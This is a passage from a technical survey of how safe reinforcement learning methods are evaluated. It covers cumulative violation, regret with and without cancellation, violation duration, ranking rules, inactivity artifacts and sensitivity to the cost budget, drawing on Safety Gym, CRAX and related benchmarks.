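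Ray and colleagues prefer a constraint to minimising cost indefinitely because reducing cost below the budget usually makes a system no safer in any useful sense. But they favour the cost rate because all cost carries risk, which is in tension with their first argument. Anyone who accepts that safety stops improving below the budget has a reason to report cumulative violation as well as the cost rate.

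Cumulative violation still allows some cancellation, because C(t) is a mean over episodes. An agent that behaved like policy B in the previous section throughout training, with a cost of 0 in most episodes and 240 in the rest, would have a cumulative violation of 0 under a budget of 25. Averaging over seeds too early has a similar effect. If two runs alternate between 0 and 50 in opposite phase, their average curve is flat at 25, within the budget. Calculating the excess for each run before averaging avoids this problem.

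The two measures can also draw on different data. The cost rate covers every step the agent takes during training. Tomilin and colleagues calculate cumulative violation from the policy's evaluated cost at points along the training curve, so it describes the policies at those points rather than every unsafe event during training. Stooke and colleagues estimate their sum from the training data.

### Regret with and without cancellation

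Theoretical work on CMDPs makes the same distinction. It judges a learning algorithm by its regret, the total amount by which it falls short of a standard over K training episodes. For reward, the standard is the best feasible policy, and for cost it is the budget. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, define constraint regret in two ways. If π_k is the policy in episode k, then

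regret with cancellation = sum over k of (J_c(π_k) − d)

regret without cancellation = sum over k of max(0, J_c(π_k) − d).

With cancellation, an episode that is 25 under the budget makes up for one that is 25 over. Without it, safe episodes contribute nothing.

These sums correspond closely to the measures above. Dividing regret with cancellation by K gives ρ_c × T − d, apart from random variation between episodes, so Ray and colleagues' test is whether this regret is zero or less. Dividing regret without cancellation by K × d gives cumulative violation.

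A typical theorem shows that regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, K, so the average per episode tends to zero. If regret grows in proportion to √K, for example, the average after a million episodes is a tenth of the average after 10,000. For a run that alternates between costs of 0 and 50, regret with cancellation never exceeds 25. Without cancellation, it grows by an average of 12.5 per episode and reaches 125,000 after 10,000 episodes.

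Efroni and colleagues analysed four algorithms for problems with a limited number of states and actions. Two of them replan in every episode by solving a linear program that includes the constraint. The researchers proved that regret without cancellation grows no faster than √K for these two, up to logarithmic factors. The other two use Lagrange multipliers, which takes less computation and is closer to what most practical methods do. Efroni and colleagues could prove a √K bound for these only with cancellation, and they left open whether a stronger guarantee was possible.

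The multiplier's update rule shows where the difficulty comes from. Each update changes λ by at least η(J_c − d), because the rule never lets λ fall below zero. Adding up K updates from a starting value of zero gives

sum over k of (J_c(π_k) − d) ≤ λ_K / η,

where λ_K is the multiplier at the end. A proof that λ stays small therefore limits regret with cancellation directly. It does not limit regret without cancellation. With η = 0.01 and d = 25, a cost of 50 raises λ by 0.25 and a cost of 0 lowers it by 0.25, and this can go on indefinitely while λ stays small.

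Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) settled the open question in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* by proving that an algorithm of this kind, which updates the policy and the multiplier together, can keep regret without cancellation growing more slowly than K. They point out that the older guarantees made only the final mixture of policies safe, not the learning process.

Cancellation-free guarantees have since become a common goal. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) gives bounds for both kinds of violation and explains that, without cancellation, an agent cannot make up for large early violations by playing very safe policies later. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) also covers both. It gets the stronger guarantee by changing the multiplier's update so that only estimated violations accumulate,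 so a safe episode no longer offsets an unsafe one.

Greater safety during training can reduce reward. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) trains against a stricter budget than the real one and relaxes the margin over time. Its total violation, counted without letting safe episodes offset unsafe ones, hardly grows with the number of episodes, K, but its bound on reward regret grows as K^(5/6). For a million episodes, K^(5/6) is 100,000, compared with 1,000 for √K. The constants in such bounds differ, so these figures compare growth rates, not how much reward an agent would lose.

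Cancellation can also happen within an episode, when an agent offsets a dangerous moment by being careful later. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) prevents this by setting a limit for each step and adding up any excess. This suits limits on force or temperature, where a low reading later does not undo the damage from a high one.

Reward regret also has a cancellation problem. An agent that violates the constraint can earn more than the best feasible policy, and this surplus can hide reward it lost in other episodes. High reward during training may therefore come from violations rather than fast learning. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) bounds the surplus for a learner that repeatedly chooses between controllers. In any round, the learner can beat the best safe policy only by exceeding the budget, and by at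 most λ* times the excess, where λ* is the multiplier at the optimal solution. If λ* is 0.2, exceeding the budget by 25 can bring at most 5 units of extra reward.

### How long violations last

The order of unsafe steps affects neither the cost rate nor cumulative violation. Eight consecutive steps in a hazard count the same as eight brief contacts spread over an episode. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, argue that long violations are more harmful than occasional short ones, and that brief contacts teach the agent more about where the boundary lies. They propose a measure called expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), which they calculate as follows:

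1. For each training episode, find the longest unbroken run of steps with a cost, and divide it by the length of the episode.
2. For each batch of episodes that the agent collects before updating its policy, take the largest of these values.
3. Average the results over batches.

In a 50-step episode, the value is 0.16 if the longest run of unsafe steps is eight and 0.06 if it is three. Eckel and colleagues calculate EMCC separately for each third of training and average only the worst tenth of batches to focus on the most dangerous behaviour.

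They tested five methods on Circle2D, a simple task in which the agent tries to get close to the centre of a circular forbidden region. On the hardest level, CPO and WCSAC, which constrains the average of the worst costs instead of the overall mean, both had a cost rate of 0.11. In the last third of training, however, CPO had an EMCC of 0.20 and WCSAC had one of 0.50. This means that in the worst batches, the WCSAC agent stayed in the forbidden region for about 25 consecutive steps of a 50-step episode, compared with about 10 for the CPO agent.

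A low EMCC can also come from an agent that ignores the constraint. On the same level, TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest EMCC in the last third, 0.19. It had learned to drive through the forbidden region by the shortest route, which took 9 steps per episode and exceeded the budget of 5. Eckel and colleagues therefore advise reading EMCC together with the cost curve. CPO's final policy also exceeded the budget, with a cost of 8.3, while WCSAC's had almost no cost. Each result is an average over only three seeds.

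EMCC is more useful when episodes can end early. In a hopping task with a speed limit, TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower episodic cost than SAC-LB early in training, partly because its robot fell sooner. Once Eckel and colleagues accounted for episode length, TRPO-Lagrangian had the longer violations, with an EMCC of 0.85 compared with 0.76 for SAC-LB.

Batch size also affects EMCC. Suppose one episode in 20 contains a violation lasting half the episode, and the others contain none. If each batch is a single episode, half of the worst tenth of batches contain a violation, and the EMCC is 0.25. If each batch has ten episodes, about 40% of batches contain one, so all of the worst tenth do, and the EMCC is 0.5. In the Circle2D experiments, CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian used batches of ten and the other methods used single episodes. Larger batches tend to raise CPO's EMCC, so they cannot explain why CPO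 scored lower than WCSAC. In general, though, researchers would need to group episodes the same way for every method to compare them fairly.

Whether one long violation is worse than several short ones depends on the type of harm. A motor that runs too hot for eight consecutive seconds may burn out, but it may be undamaged if it has time to cool between eight separate seconds of overheating. For collisions, several short violations may be worse, since eight separate impacts are probably more harmful than one continuous scrape along a wall.

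### How quickly training recovers

EMCC describes violations within an episode. Violations can also last for many episodes, until training changes the policy enough to bring its cost back down. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) proposes measures for this longer timescale. It divides training into epochs of 20,000 steps and compares each epoch's average episodic cost with the budget.

- Violation frequency is the share of epochs with an average cost above the budget, leaving out the first 30% of training.
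- Time to safety is the number of epochs from the start of a violation until the cost is back within the budget.
- Reward preservation is the return after recovery divided by the return before it.

Their method, also called CSPO, adds a correction to the Lagrangian update whenever the cost exceeds the budget. The correction is meant to bring the policy back within budget quickly without overshooting. The table gives results from three Safety-Gymnasium tasks, averaged over seeds. PPO-PID is PPO with Stooke and colleagues' modified multiplier.

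| Method | PointGoal: time to safety | PointGoal: epochs over budget | PointButton: time to safety | PointButton: epochs over budget | Hopper: time to safety | Hopper: epochs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSPO | 3.1 | 66 | 3.7 | 104 | 2.3 | 13 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 7.1 | 112 | 5.1 | 83 | 20.7 | 83 |
| PPO-PID | 6.5 | 144 | 5.0 | 125 | 9.5 | 114 |

On PointGoal, CSPO's time to safety, the number of steps it took to recover from a violation, was about 62,000, compared with about 142,000 for PPO-Lagrangian. CSPO had the shortest time to safety on six of the nine tasks. On PointButton it also recovered faster than PPO-Lagrangian, but it spent more epochs over the budget because it exceeded it more often. Time to safety alone would favour a method with many short violations over one with a few longer ones.

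Violation frequency ignores the start of training, when the agent knows least about what is dangerous. In Eckel and colleagues' experiments, the methods that learn only from fresh experience mostly had their longest violations in the first third of training. Violation frequency therefore shows whether violations become rare later in training, but not how much harm a method does while learning. Time to safety is undefined for a violation that never ends, so a run that goes over the budget and stays there needs separate treatment.

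Reward preservation works as a measure when returns are well above zero. On Hopper, PPO-Lagrangian kept 82% of its return on average when it recovered, and CSPO kept all of it. But on the CarButton task, some methods had final returns below zero, and others had returns only slightly above it. If a return falls from −1 to −2, the ratio of the new return to the old one is 2, which looks like a doubling of reward even though performance got worse. The difference between the two returns would be a more reliable measure on such tasks.

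### Training-time results in CRAX

Tomilin and colleagues measured cumulative violation for four methods on the easiest level of all eight CRAX tasks, with ten seeds each. They also measured how fast each method learned, using reward efficiency, which is the average return over all of training divided by the best final return that any of the constrained methods reached on that task. A method that learns a good policy early scores close to 1. Adding a constrained method with a higher final return to the comparison would lower the other methods' scores.

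P3O, which increases its penalty on cost when the agent violates the constraint, had the highest average efficiency, at 0.59, compared with 0.51 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.48 for PPO-PID. It learned faster than both on five of the eight tasks. It also had the highest cumulative violation on every task where any method exceeded the budget, except one in which a robot circles inside a boundary. On Humanoid Velocity, where a humanoid must keep to a speed limit, its average excess was larger than the budget. A designer training in simulation might accept these violations in return for faster learning, but P3O would be a poor choice for training on a real robot.

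FOCOPS was the only method that stayed within the budget throughout training on Humanoid Velocity, though the other three met it by the end. However, FOCOPS barely learned the task, and an agent that hardly runs is unlikely to break a speed limit. Staying within the budget is therefore weak evidence that FOCOPS explores safely. Cumulative violation should be reported with a measure of learning, just as final cost should be reported with final return.

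No method exceeded the budget at any point on the two tasks where the constraint was not binding, but every method had noticeable violations on the circling task and a box-pushing task. Tomilin and colleagues explain that the agent has to discover which behaviour is unsafe before it can avoid it.

PPO-PID had a lower cumulative violation than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either of them violated the constraint, although the two ended training with similar results. This agrees with what Stooke and colleagues found when they trained a four-legged robot in Safety Gym with many different update speeds for the multiplier. With the original rule, a faster update reduced the total excess but eventually also reduced the return, because the multiplier swung between extremes. Adding a term that responds to the current excess allowed high returns with a fairly low total excess, which the original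 rule did not achieve at any of those speeds.

In Belouadah and colleagues' experiments, PPO-PID spent more epochs over the budget than PPO-Lagrangian on seven of nine tasks, although it also recovered faster on seven. These results need not conflict with those in CRAX, even apart from the differences in tasks and settings, because a controller that holds the cost close to the budget will often go slightly over it. If the cost alternates between 24 and 26 under a budget of 25, the violation frequency is 50%, but the cumulative violation is only 0.02.

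## How are methods ranked when one earns more and another costs less?

Ranking two methods is easy when one has both the higher return and the lower cost. Usually, though, the method that earns more also costs more. Ray and colleagues proposed two rules for such cases in 2019:

1. Any agent that satisfies the constraint ranks above any agent that violates it, whatever their returns.
2. Between two agents that satisfy the constraint after equally long training, one ranks higher only if it Pareto-dominates the other on return and cost rate. It must be at least as good on both and better on one.

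Suppose agents A, B and C all finish training with a final cost within the budget. A has a return of 20 and a cost rate over training of 0.030, B has 18 and 0.035, and C has 15 and 0.020. A dominates B because it has a higher return and a lower cost rate. A has a higher return than C but also a higher cost rate, so neither ranks above the other under these rules. An agent with a return of 40 and a final cost just over the budget ranks below all three.

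### The 2019 results

Ray and colleagues tested five algorithms on 18 Safety Gym environments, with three seeds each. The table gives each algorithm's average results as fractions of unconstrained PPO's. A violation of 0 means the final policies stayed within the budget, and 1 means they exceeded it by as much as PPO did.

| Method | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (no constraint) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
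| TRPO (no constraint) | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

CPO ranks last of the three constrained methods, although its return was more than twice that of either of the others. On average, its excess over the cost budget was 59% of PPO's, which contradicts the 2017 paper that introduced CPO. Neither Lagrangian method dominates the other, because TRPO-Lagrangian had the higher return and the lower final violation, but PPO-Lagrangian incurred slightly less cost during training.

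Strictly, no method in the table has a violation of zero. Ray and colleagues accept an average "within noise of zero" but don't say how large the noise may be. A rough calculation suggests that the Lagrangian scores are small enough to be noise. Suppose a method's cost is normally distributed across runs, with a mean equal to the budget of 25 and a standard deviation of 5. Runs below the budget count as zero, so the average excess is 0.4 × 5, or 2. If PPO's cost is 100, its excess is 75, and the method scores 2/75, or 0.027. PPO-Lagrangian's 0.026 could come from policies whose average cost equals the budget. But it could also come from perfect compliance in 17 environments and an excess of nearly half PPO's in the 18th, because 0.47/18 is also 0.026.

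### Normalised scores

Returns and costs differ in scale from one environment to another, so Ray and colleagues divide by PPO's results before averaging:

normalised return = J_r / J_r(PPO)

normalised violation = max(0, J_c − d) / max(10⁻⁶, J_c(PPO) − d)

normalised cost rate = ρ_c / ρ_c(PPO)

Suppose d = 25 and PPO has a return of 30 and a cost of 100. An agent with a return of 24 and a cost of 40 then has a normalised return of 24/30, or 0.8, and a normalised violation of (40 − 25)/(100 − 25), or 0.2. The max(0, …) in the numerator keeps a very low cost in one environment from offsetting a violation in another.

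The denominator distorts scores when PPO exceeds the budget only slightly or not at all. If PPO stays within the budget, the denominator is 10⁻⁶, and an agent that exceeds the budget by a single unit scores a million. In an average over eight tasks, that one result would contribute 125,000 and outweigh all the others. This didn't happen in Safety Gym, where PPO's average violation of 1.0 implies that it exceeded the budget in every environment. It would have happened in CRAX. On the Level 1 task in which a humanoid moves under a low ceiling, Tomilin and colleagues found that PPO stayed within the budget but SAC, another algorithm that ignores cost, did not.

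Scores are also misleading when PPO's excess is small but not zero. PPO-Sauté is a constrained method that adds the remaining safety budget to the agent's observations. On the hardest level of CRAX's walking task, it exceeded the budget by 10.1 and PPO exceeded it by 11.7, which gives a normalised violation of 0.86. On the hardest box-pushing task, PPO-Sauté exceeded the budget by 268.6 and PPO by 436.3, so PPO-Sauté got a better score, 0.62, for a far larger violation.

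Dividing a method's return by a reference method's return works only if the reference return is positive, as Ray and colleagues require. On the hardest MetaDrive setting, Tetteh and Fleming measured an average return of −653 for PPO-Lagrangian and −468 for their own method. With PPO-Lagrangian as the reference, their method would score 0.72, below PPO-Lagrangian's 1, even though its return was better.

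Even when returns are positive, one unusual task can determine which method has the higher average. On Level 2 of the CRAX goal task, FOCOPS's return was 2.4 times PPO's. When each Level 2 return is divided by PPO's return on the same task, FOCOPS averages 0.63 over the eight tasks and PPO-Lagrangian averages 0.41. Without the goal task, FOCOPS's average falls to 0.37, below PPO-Lagrangian's 0.39.

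Tomilin and colleagues avoided using PPO as the reference for reward efficiency, their measure of learning speed. They argue that when safety requires giving up a lot of reward, dividing by an unconstrained agent's return would push all the constrained methods' scores towards zero and make them hard to tell apart.

### What an average over tasks hides

Safety Gym has 18 environments, six for each of three robots: Point, a simple robot; Car, which has two driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs. The table splits the 2019 results by robot.

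| Method | Point: return | Point: violation | Car: return | Car: violation | Doggo: return | Doggo: violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 1.005 | 0.353 | 0.794 | 0.361 | 0.552 | 1.065 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.565 | 0.014 | 0.374 | 0.022 | 0.054 | 0.019 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.348 | 0.054 | 0.373 | 0.004 | 0.0 | 0.021 |

The overall scores hide large differences between robots. PPO-Lagrangian's return of 0.24 combines about 0.35 on two robots with nothing on the third. CPO's violation of 0.593 combines moderate violations with Point and Car with a violation on Doggo that is larger than PPO's on the same robot.

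Whether one method dominates another also depends on the choice of tasks. On the Point tasks, TRPO-Lagrangian dominates PPO-Lagrangian, with a higher return and a lower cost rate (0.274 against 0.278). It also dominates on the six environments that Ray and colleagues recommend to researchers with limited computing power, where the cost rates are 0.322 and 0.323. Across all 18 environments together, neither dominates. The 0.001 difference in cost rate on the six environments, measured with three seeds, is too small to support a claim of dominance.

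### Counting tasks instead of averaging

Counting tasks avoids the problem of scale. Tomilin and colleagues report two such measures for CRAX, which has eight tasks at three levels, or 24 in all. The first is the number of tasks a method wins by having the highest return among the methods with a cost below 25. The second is the share of tasks on which the method's cost is below 25.

A third way to rank methods is to count the tasks on which each one is Pareto-efficient, meaning that no other method dominates it. The last column of the table gives this count, based on the average returns and final costs that Tomilin and colleagues published.

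| Method | Wins | Tasks kept safe | Tasks where Pareto-efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 8 | 71% | 11 |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 83% | 12 |
| CRPO | 3 | 58% | 15 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 96% | 11 |
| PPO (no constraint) | 2 | 12% | 16 |
| PPO with fixed penalty | 1 | 50% | 14 |
| PPO-PID | 1 | 79% | 2 |
| PPO-Sauté | 1 | 25% | 11 |

Each column has a different leader: P3O has the most wins, PPO-Lagrangian kept the most tasks safe, and unconstrained PPO is Pareto-efficient most often.

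Counting wins suits someone who will use only the best safe method for each task. Every win counts equally, whatever the margin. On the Level 1 box-pushing task, FOCOPS won with a return of 64.3, and the next-best safe method earned 26.6. On the hardest version of a task in which a six-legged robot must walk with four of its feet off the ground, P3O won with a return of 0.1 because the other safe methods earned 0.0. The number of wins also depends on which methods are compared. PPO-Lagrangian finished second to P3O on three tasks, so leaving P3O out would raise PPO-Lagrangian's total from two wins to five.

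The strict cut-off also affects the rankings. On the Level 1 goal task, FOCOPS had the highest return, 37.2, but its cost of 25.1 exceeded the limit, so PPO-Lagrangian won with a return of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9. If costs up to 25.5 counted as safe, CRPO would have five wins instead of three and PPO-Lagrangian one instead of two, with the same trained policies.

The share of tasks kept safe does not account for return. FOCOPS kept 20 of the 24 tasks safe, but on half of those it earned less than 11% of PPO's return. PPO-Lagrangian earned that little on only two of its 23 safe tasks. The constraint explains only some of the lost return. On the easiest humanoid speed-limit task, PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the budget and earned more than ten times as much as FOCOPS.

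Pareto efficiency sets no limit on how much extra cost a gain in return can justify. The method with the highest return on a task is therefore always Pareto-efficient, however high its cost. The method with the lowest cost is too, unless another method has the same cost and a higher return. PPO ranks first on this count because it ignores cost, which often produces the highest return.

### Weighted scores

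In *SafeOR-Gym*, Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025) first ranked methods by Pareto efficiency. They tested eight methods on operations research problems, such as scheduling power plants and managing supply-chain stock. They object to a single fixed score because reward and safety conflict, and adding them together can hide how a method trades one for the other.

To choose among the Pareto-efficient methods, they calculate

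S = αR − (1 − α)C,

where R and C are return and cost, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within an environment. With α = 1, only return counts, and with α = 0, only cost counts. They try 101 evenly spaced values of α, and the best-performing method is the one that scores highest over the largest part of the range. The table gives the number of environments, out of eight, in which four of the methods met each standard.

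| Method | Cost within budget | Pareto-efficient | Best-performing |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| CPO | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| FOCOPS | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 2 | 4 | 2 |

TRPO-Lagrangian ranks first on all three counts, but it exceeded the budget in at least two of the environments where it was Pareto-efficient. The order of CPO and SAC-Lagrangian depends on the summary used, because CPO met the budget twice as often but SAC-Lagrangian was Pareto-efficient four times as often.

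S does not depend on the budget, so a method that breaks the constraint can still rank first. Ramanujam and colleagues also warn that rescaling can shrink large differences in violation and favour high-reward methods. Suppose the budget is 25, method A has a return of 80 and a cost of 20, and method B has a return of 100 and a cost of 60. If only these two are compared, A scores 0 for every α and B scores 2α − 1, so each ranks first over half the range of α. If we add a poor method with a return of 60 and a cost of 420 and rescale over all three, B's cost becomes 0.1. B then ranks first whenever α is above 0.17, even though its cost is more than twice the budget.

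Trying many values of α still requires a preference, because an even spread gives equal weight to someone who cares almost entirely about return and someone who cares almost entirely about safety.

### Feasibility first, or the whole tradeoff?

One reason to rank methods by feasibility first is that a safety constraint is meant to keep a system away from conditions that lead to harm, which is how engineers normally make systems safe. Ray and colleagues argue that such a requirement should stay separate from task performance. If a regulator won't allow a robot that exceeds a certain collision rate, it doesn't matter how fast that robot works. A weighted score would bring back the problem of finding a weight that gives the required level of safety.

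Feasibility-first ranking also prevents a method from ranking higher by violating constraints. Violating a binding constraint usually increases reward, as CPO's return in the 2019 table suggests. Under any score that adds return and cost, a large enough increase in return can offset the violation.

Many cost budgets are arbitrary, which is a reason to show the whole tradeoff. Researchers picked the usual budget of 25, and Tomilin and colleagues point out that acceptable risk differs greatly between applications, with nuclear reactor control allowing no margin for error. When the budget is arbitrary, feasibility-first ranking lets a trivial difference in cost decide the order. On the Level 1 goal task, it places the fixed-penalty agent, with a return of 27.1, above FOCOPS, with a return of 37.2, because FOCOPS exceeds the cost limit by 0.1. It also doesn't rank the agents that exceed the limit,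 so it treats a cost of 26 the same as a cost of 400.

Which argument is stronger depends on where the budget comes from. If the limit marks a real threshold of harm, methods should be ranked first by whether they meet it, with results close to it treated as inconclusive. If a benchmark's budget is only a convention, publishing every method's return and cost on every task is more useful than any ranking, because readers can apply their own limits. Those results still show only how each method behaves when trained for a budget of 25, so measuring the full tradeoff requires training under several budgets.

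### Low cost through inactivity

An agent that stands still does well under both of the 2019 rules. If only movement can cause harm, its cost is zero, so it ranks above every agent that violates the constraint. Only another agent that never incurred cost in training could dominate it. PPO-Lagrangian had a similar result with the Doggo robot, where it satisfied the constraint about as well as with the other robots but earned no reward.

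Average return doesn't always show when a policy avoids cost by hardly moving. On the hardest MetaDrive setting, Tetteh and Fleming's method had far more cost-free episodes with a return below 20 than PPO-Lagrangian did (28.6% against 5.2%), mostly from two of its ten training seeds, but its average return was still higher. When crashes drive returns far below zero, episodes in which the car hardly moves raise the average.

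The share of such episodes can be used to correct the catastrophe rates. None of these episodes can be a catastrophe, which requires a cost above four times the budget, so leaving them out raises the rate from 31.6% to 33.3% for PPO-Lagrangian and from 19.4% to 27.2% for the new method. The gap shrinks from 12.2 percentage points to 6.2, so inactivity could account for about half of the apparent improvement. The correction is rough because a low return doesn't prove that a car was idle.

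Tetteh and Fleming measured progress directly on their racing track, over 50 episodes for each trained policy. They used path length, which is the total distance driven, and net progress, which is how much closer the car came to its current goal than it was at the start.

| Method | Stages completed | Path length | Net progress | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (no constraint) | 0 of 7 | 5.69 | 2.29 | 342.0 |
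| PPO-Lagrangian | 0 of 7 | 3.47 | 1.05 | 85.8 |
| CPO | 0 of 7 | 2.23 | 0.53 | 38.9 |
| Tetteh and Fleming's method | 0 of 7 | 2.31 | 0.40 | 15.7 |

The methods used different training settings, so the table can't establish which algorithm is best. Ranking by cost alone would put Tetteh and Fleming's method first, since it is the only one of the four within the budget of 25, but it made the least progress. No method completed a stage.

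Path length identifies a parked car but not one that drives in circles. Tetteh and Fleming's cars drove slightly further than CPO's but made less net progress. PPO incurred about 60 units of cost per unit of distance and Tetteh and Fleming's method about 7, but this difference doesn't show that their method drives more carefully. Barriers are roughly ten times as common near the checkpoints as elsewhere, so a car that stays away from the checkpoints also avoids the most dangerous parts of the track. Comparing how safely two methods drive the course requires policies that can complete at least some of it.

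Return can measure progress if it includes only task reward. Some methods on the racing track trained with a bonus for camera images that resembled good driving. One version of CPO logged a training return of 63.9, of which 63.6 came from the bonus. Tetteh and Fleming therefore compare returns without the bonus and treat a low cost with a return near zero as a failure to learn the task rather than safe driving.

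The task's reward can cause the same confusion. In the CRAX task with a low ceiling, the humanoid earns 1 point per step on top of its reward for moving forwards. A humanoid that held a crouch for all 1,000 steps could collect almost 1,000 points without going anywhere. FOCOPS earned only 376 on the hardest level of that task but still counts as safe there. Reporting the distance covered would distinguish crouching in place from walking.

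Inactive methods are easier to recognise when the best possible result is known. For most of their problems, Ramanujam and colleagues could calculate the highest return possible without breaking any constraint. They count an environment as solved to reasonable optimality if a method comes within 35% of that return with a cost below 25. No method met this standard in three of the eight environments, including two of the three where TRPO-Lagrangian performed best.

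Designers can also define the cost so that inactivity adds to it. In the SafeOR-Gym problem of scheduling maintenance at a gas plant, unmet customer demand adds to the cost, so a plant that shuts down to avoid equipment failures still incurs a cost for the gas it doesn't supply.

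## How much does the verdict depend on the cost budget?

Most rankings in the previous section use a single cost budget of 25. Changing the budget can change whether a method passes, which method comes first, and whether the constraint has any effect.

### Where the budget of 25 comes from

Safety Gym's environments report a cost at every step but set no limit on it. Ray and colleagues left the limit to the system's designer. In their own experiments, they used a limit of d = 25 for every robot and task. They listed this number among the training settings and did not derive it from a safety requirement.

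The cost budget allows a robot an average of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode, whether they come from one slow crossing of a hazard or 25 brief collisions with moving objects.

Later researchers adopted 25 as the budget for quite different problems. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) uses it for robots running under a speed limit and cites the 2020 FOCOPS paper as recommending it. Ramanujam and colleagues use it as a cut-off in scheduling and supply-chain problems. Tomilin and colleagues use it for every CRAX task, although episodes range from 200 to 2,000 steps. If each unsafe step added 1 to the cost, a budget of 25 would allow 12.5% of steps to be unsafe in the shortest episodes and 1.25% in the longest.

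An agent also has to be much more cautious on some tasks than on others to meet the same budget. The table gives the cost of unconstrained PPO on the easiest level of each CRAX task, and how much an agent would have to reduce it to reach 25.

| CRAX task, Level 1 | PPO's cost | Reduction needed |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid Velocity | 1,153.0 | 98% |
| Point Push | 227.7 | 89% |
| Point Goal | 100.4 | 75% |
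| Reacher Reach | 84.8 | 71% |
| Spider Lift | 59.5 | 58% |
| Point Circle | 45.0 | 44% |
| Humanoid Height | 20.2 | none |
| Walker Pathway | 15.0 | none |

The budget doesn't bind in the last two rows, which are the low-ceiling and walking tasks mentioned earlier. It also doesn't bind on Level 2 of Walker Pathway, where PPO's cost was 21.8. This explains PPO's two wins in the CRAX ranking, on Level 1 of Humanoid Height and Level 2 of Walker Pathway. A budget of 15 would bind on Humanoid Height but would be about equal to PPO's cost on Level 1 of Walker Pathway.

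A budget can affect training even if it is never exceeded. On Level 1 of Humanoid Height, PPO-Lagrangian earned 2,793 and PPO earned 5,230, although both stayed within the budget throughout. PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier starts at zero, and if it had stayed there, the two methods would have been almost identical. The gap may have arisen because CRAX updates the multiplier by comparing cost per step with 25/1,000, or 0.025. A humanoid that falls after 100 steps with a cost of 5 is well within the episodic budget, but its cost per step is 0.05, so the multiplier rises. Chance differences between seeds may also have contributed.

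Some researchers use stricter limits. *SB-TRPO* (2025) trains its baselines with a budget of 0 because it aims for episodes with no violations. Keswani and colleagues use budgets of 10 for Safety-Gymnasium and 5 for Bullet-Safety-Gym and MetaDrive.

### Tracing return at every level of cost

*Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) measures how return changes with allowed cost on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In four, the simple Point robot circles, reaches goals, presses buttons or pushes a box. In the other four, simulated runners called Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant must move forwards as fast as they can without breaking a speed limit.

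For each task, the researchers trained PPO with 25 different fixed multipliers from 0.1 to 10, using ten seeds each. Policies trained with higher multipliers had lower return and lower cost. The researchers averaged return and cost over the last 5% of training and over seeds, then drew a smoothed curve through the results. The curve is an empirical Pareto frontier, an estimate of the best return available at each level of cost.

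The slope of the frontier shows what a tighter budget costs in return:

slope = change in return / change in allowed cost.

If the slope of the curve of return against cost is 0.5 near a budget, reducing the budget by 10 lowers return by about 5. Spoor and colleagues found a roughly constant slope on PointButton1, where the robot presses buttons. On PointCircle1, the circling task, they found that the curve is steep up to a cost of about 20 and nearly flat after that. In their March 2026 revision, Hopper's curve is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again.

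These shapes are approximate. On PointCircle1, policies with average costs between 4 and 10 had returns of 41 to 43, and policies trained for a budget of 25 had returns of 42 to 46, so the steep part of the true frontier may end well before a cost of 20.

Slopes are also hard to compare between tasks, because multiplying every reward by 100 would make a frontier 100 times steeper without changing the task. Spoor and colleagues attribute the steeper curves of the running tasks to differences in scale, yet still describe those tasks as more restrictive. Comparing the percentage of return lost would avoid this problem. When they reduced PPO-Lagrangian's budget from 25 to 10, its return fell by 71% on the goal-reaching task, PointGoal1 (from 22.8 to 6.6), but rose slightly on PointCircle1 (from 41.8 to 42.4).

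### A different budget, a different winner

Spoor and colleagues then compared three ways of setting the multiplier at two budgets per task: a fixed value read off the earlier curves, PPO-Lagrangian, and PPO-PID. They set the derivative term in PPO-PID to zero, so their version does not respond to how quickly the cost is changing.

The table gives the method with the highest return among those within the budget. It also lists the budgets that Spoor and colleagues recommend for future tests.

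| Task | Budgets tested | Best at the lower budget | Best at the higher budget | Recommended budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 10, 25 | Fixed | PPO-PID | 20, 150 |
| PointGoal1 | 10, 25 | PPO-Lagrangian | None passed | 15, 40 |
| PointButton1 | 10, 25 | PPO-Lagrangian | PPO-PID | 50, 150 |
| PointPush1 | 10, 25 | PPO-Lagrangian | PPO-PID | 10, 50 |
| Hopper | 25, 400 | PPO-Lagrangian | PPO-PID | 5, 200, 400 |
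| Walker2d | 25, 400 | PPO-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian | 5, 400 |
| HalfCheetah | 25, 400 | PPO-PID | Fixed | 5, 400 |
| Ant | 25, 400 | PPO-PID | PPO-Lagrangian | 5, 400 |

Only Walker2d has the same winner at cost budgets of 10 and 25. PPO-PID won none of the four Point tasks at 10 and three of them at 25. Researchers who tested only at 25 would probably recommend PPO-PID, while those who tested only at 10 would recommend PPO-Lagrangian.

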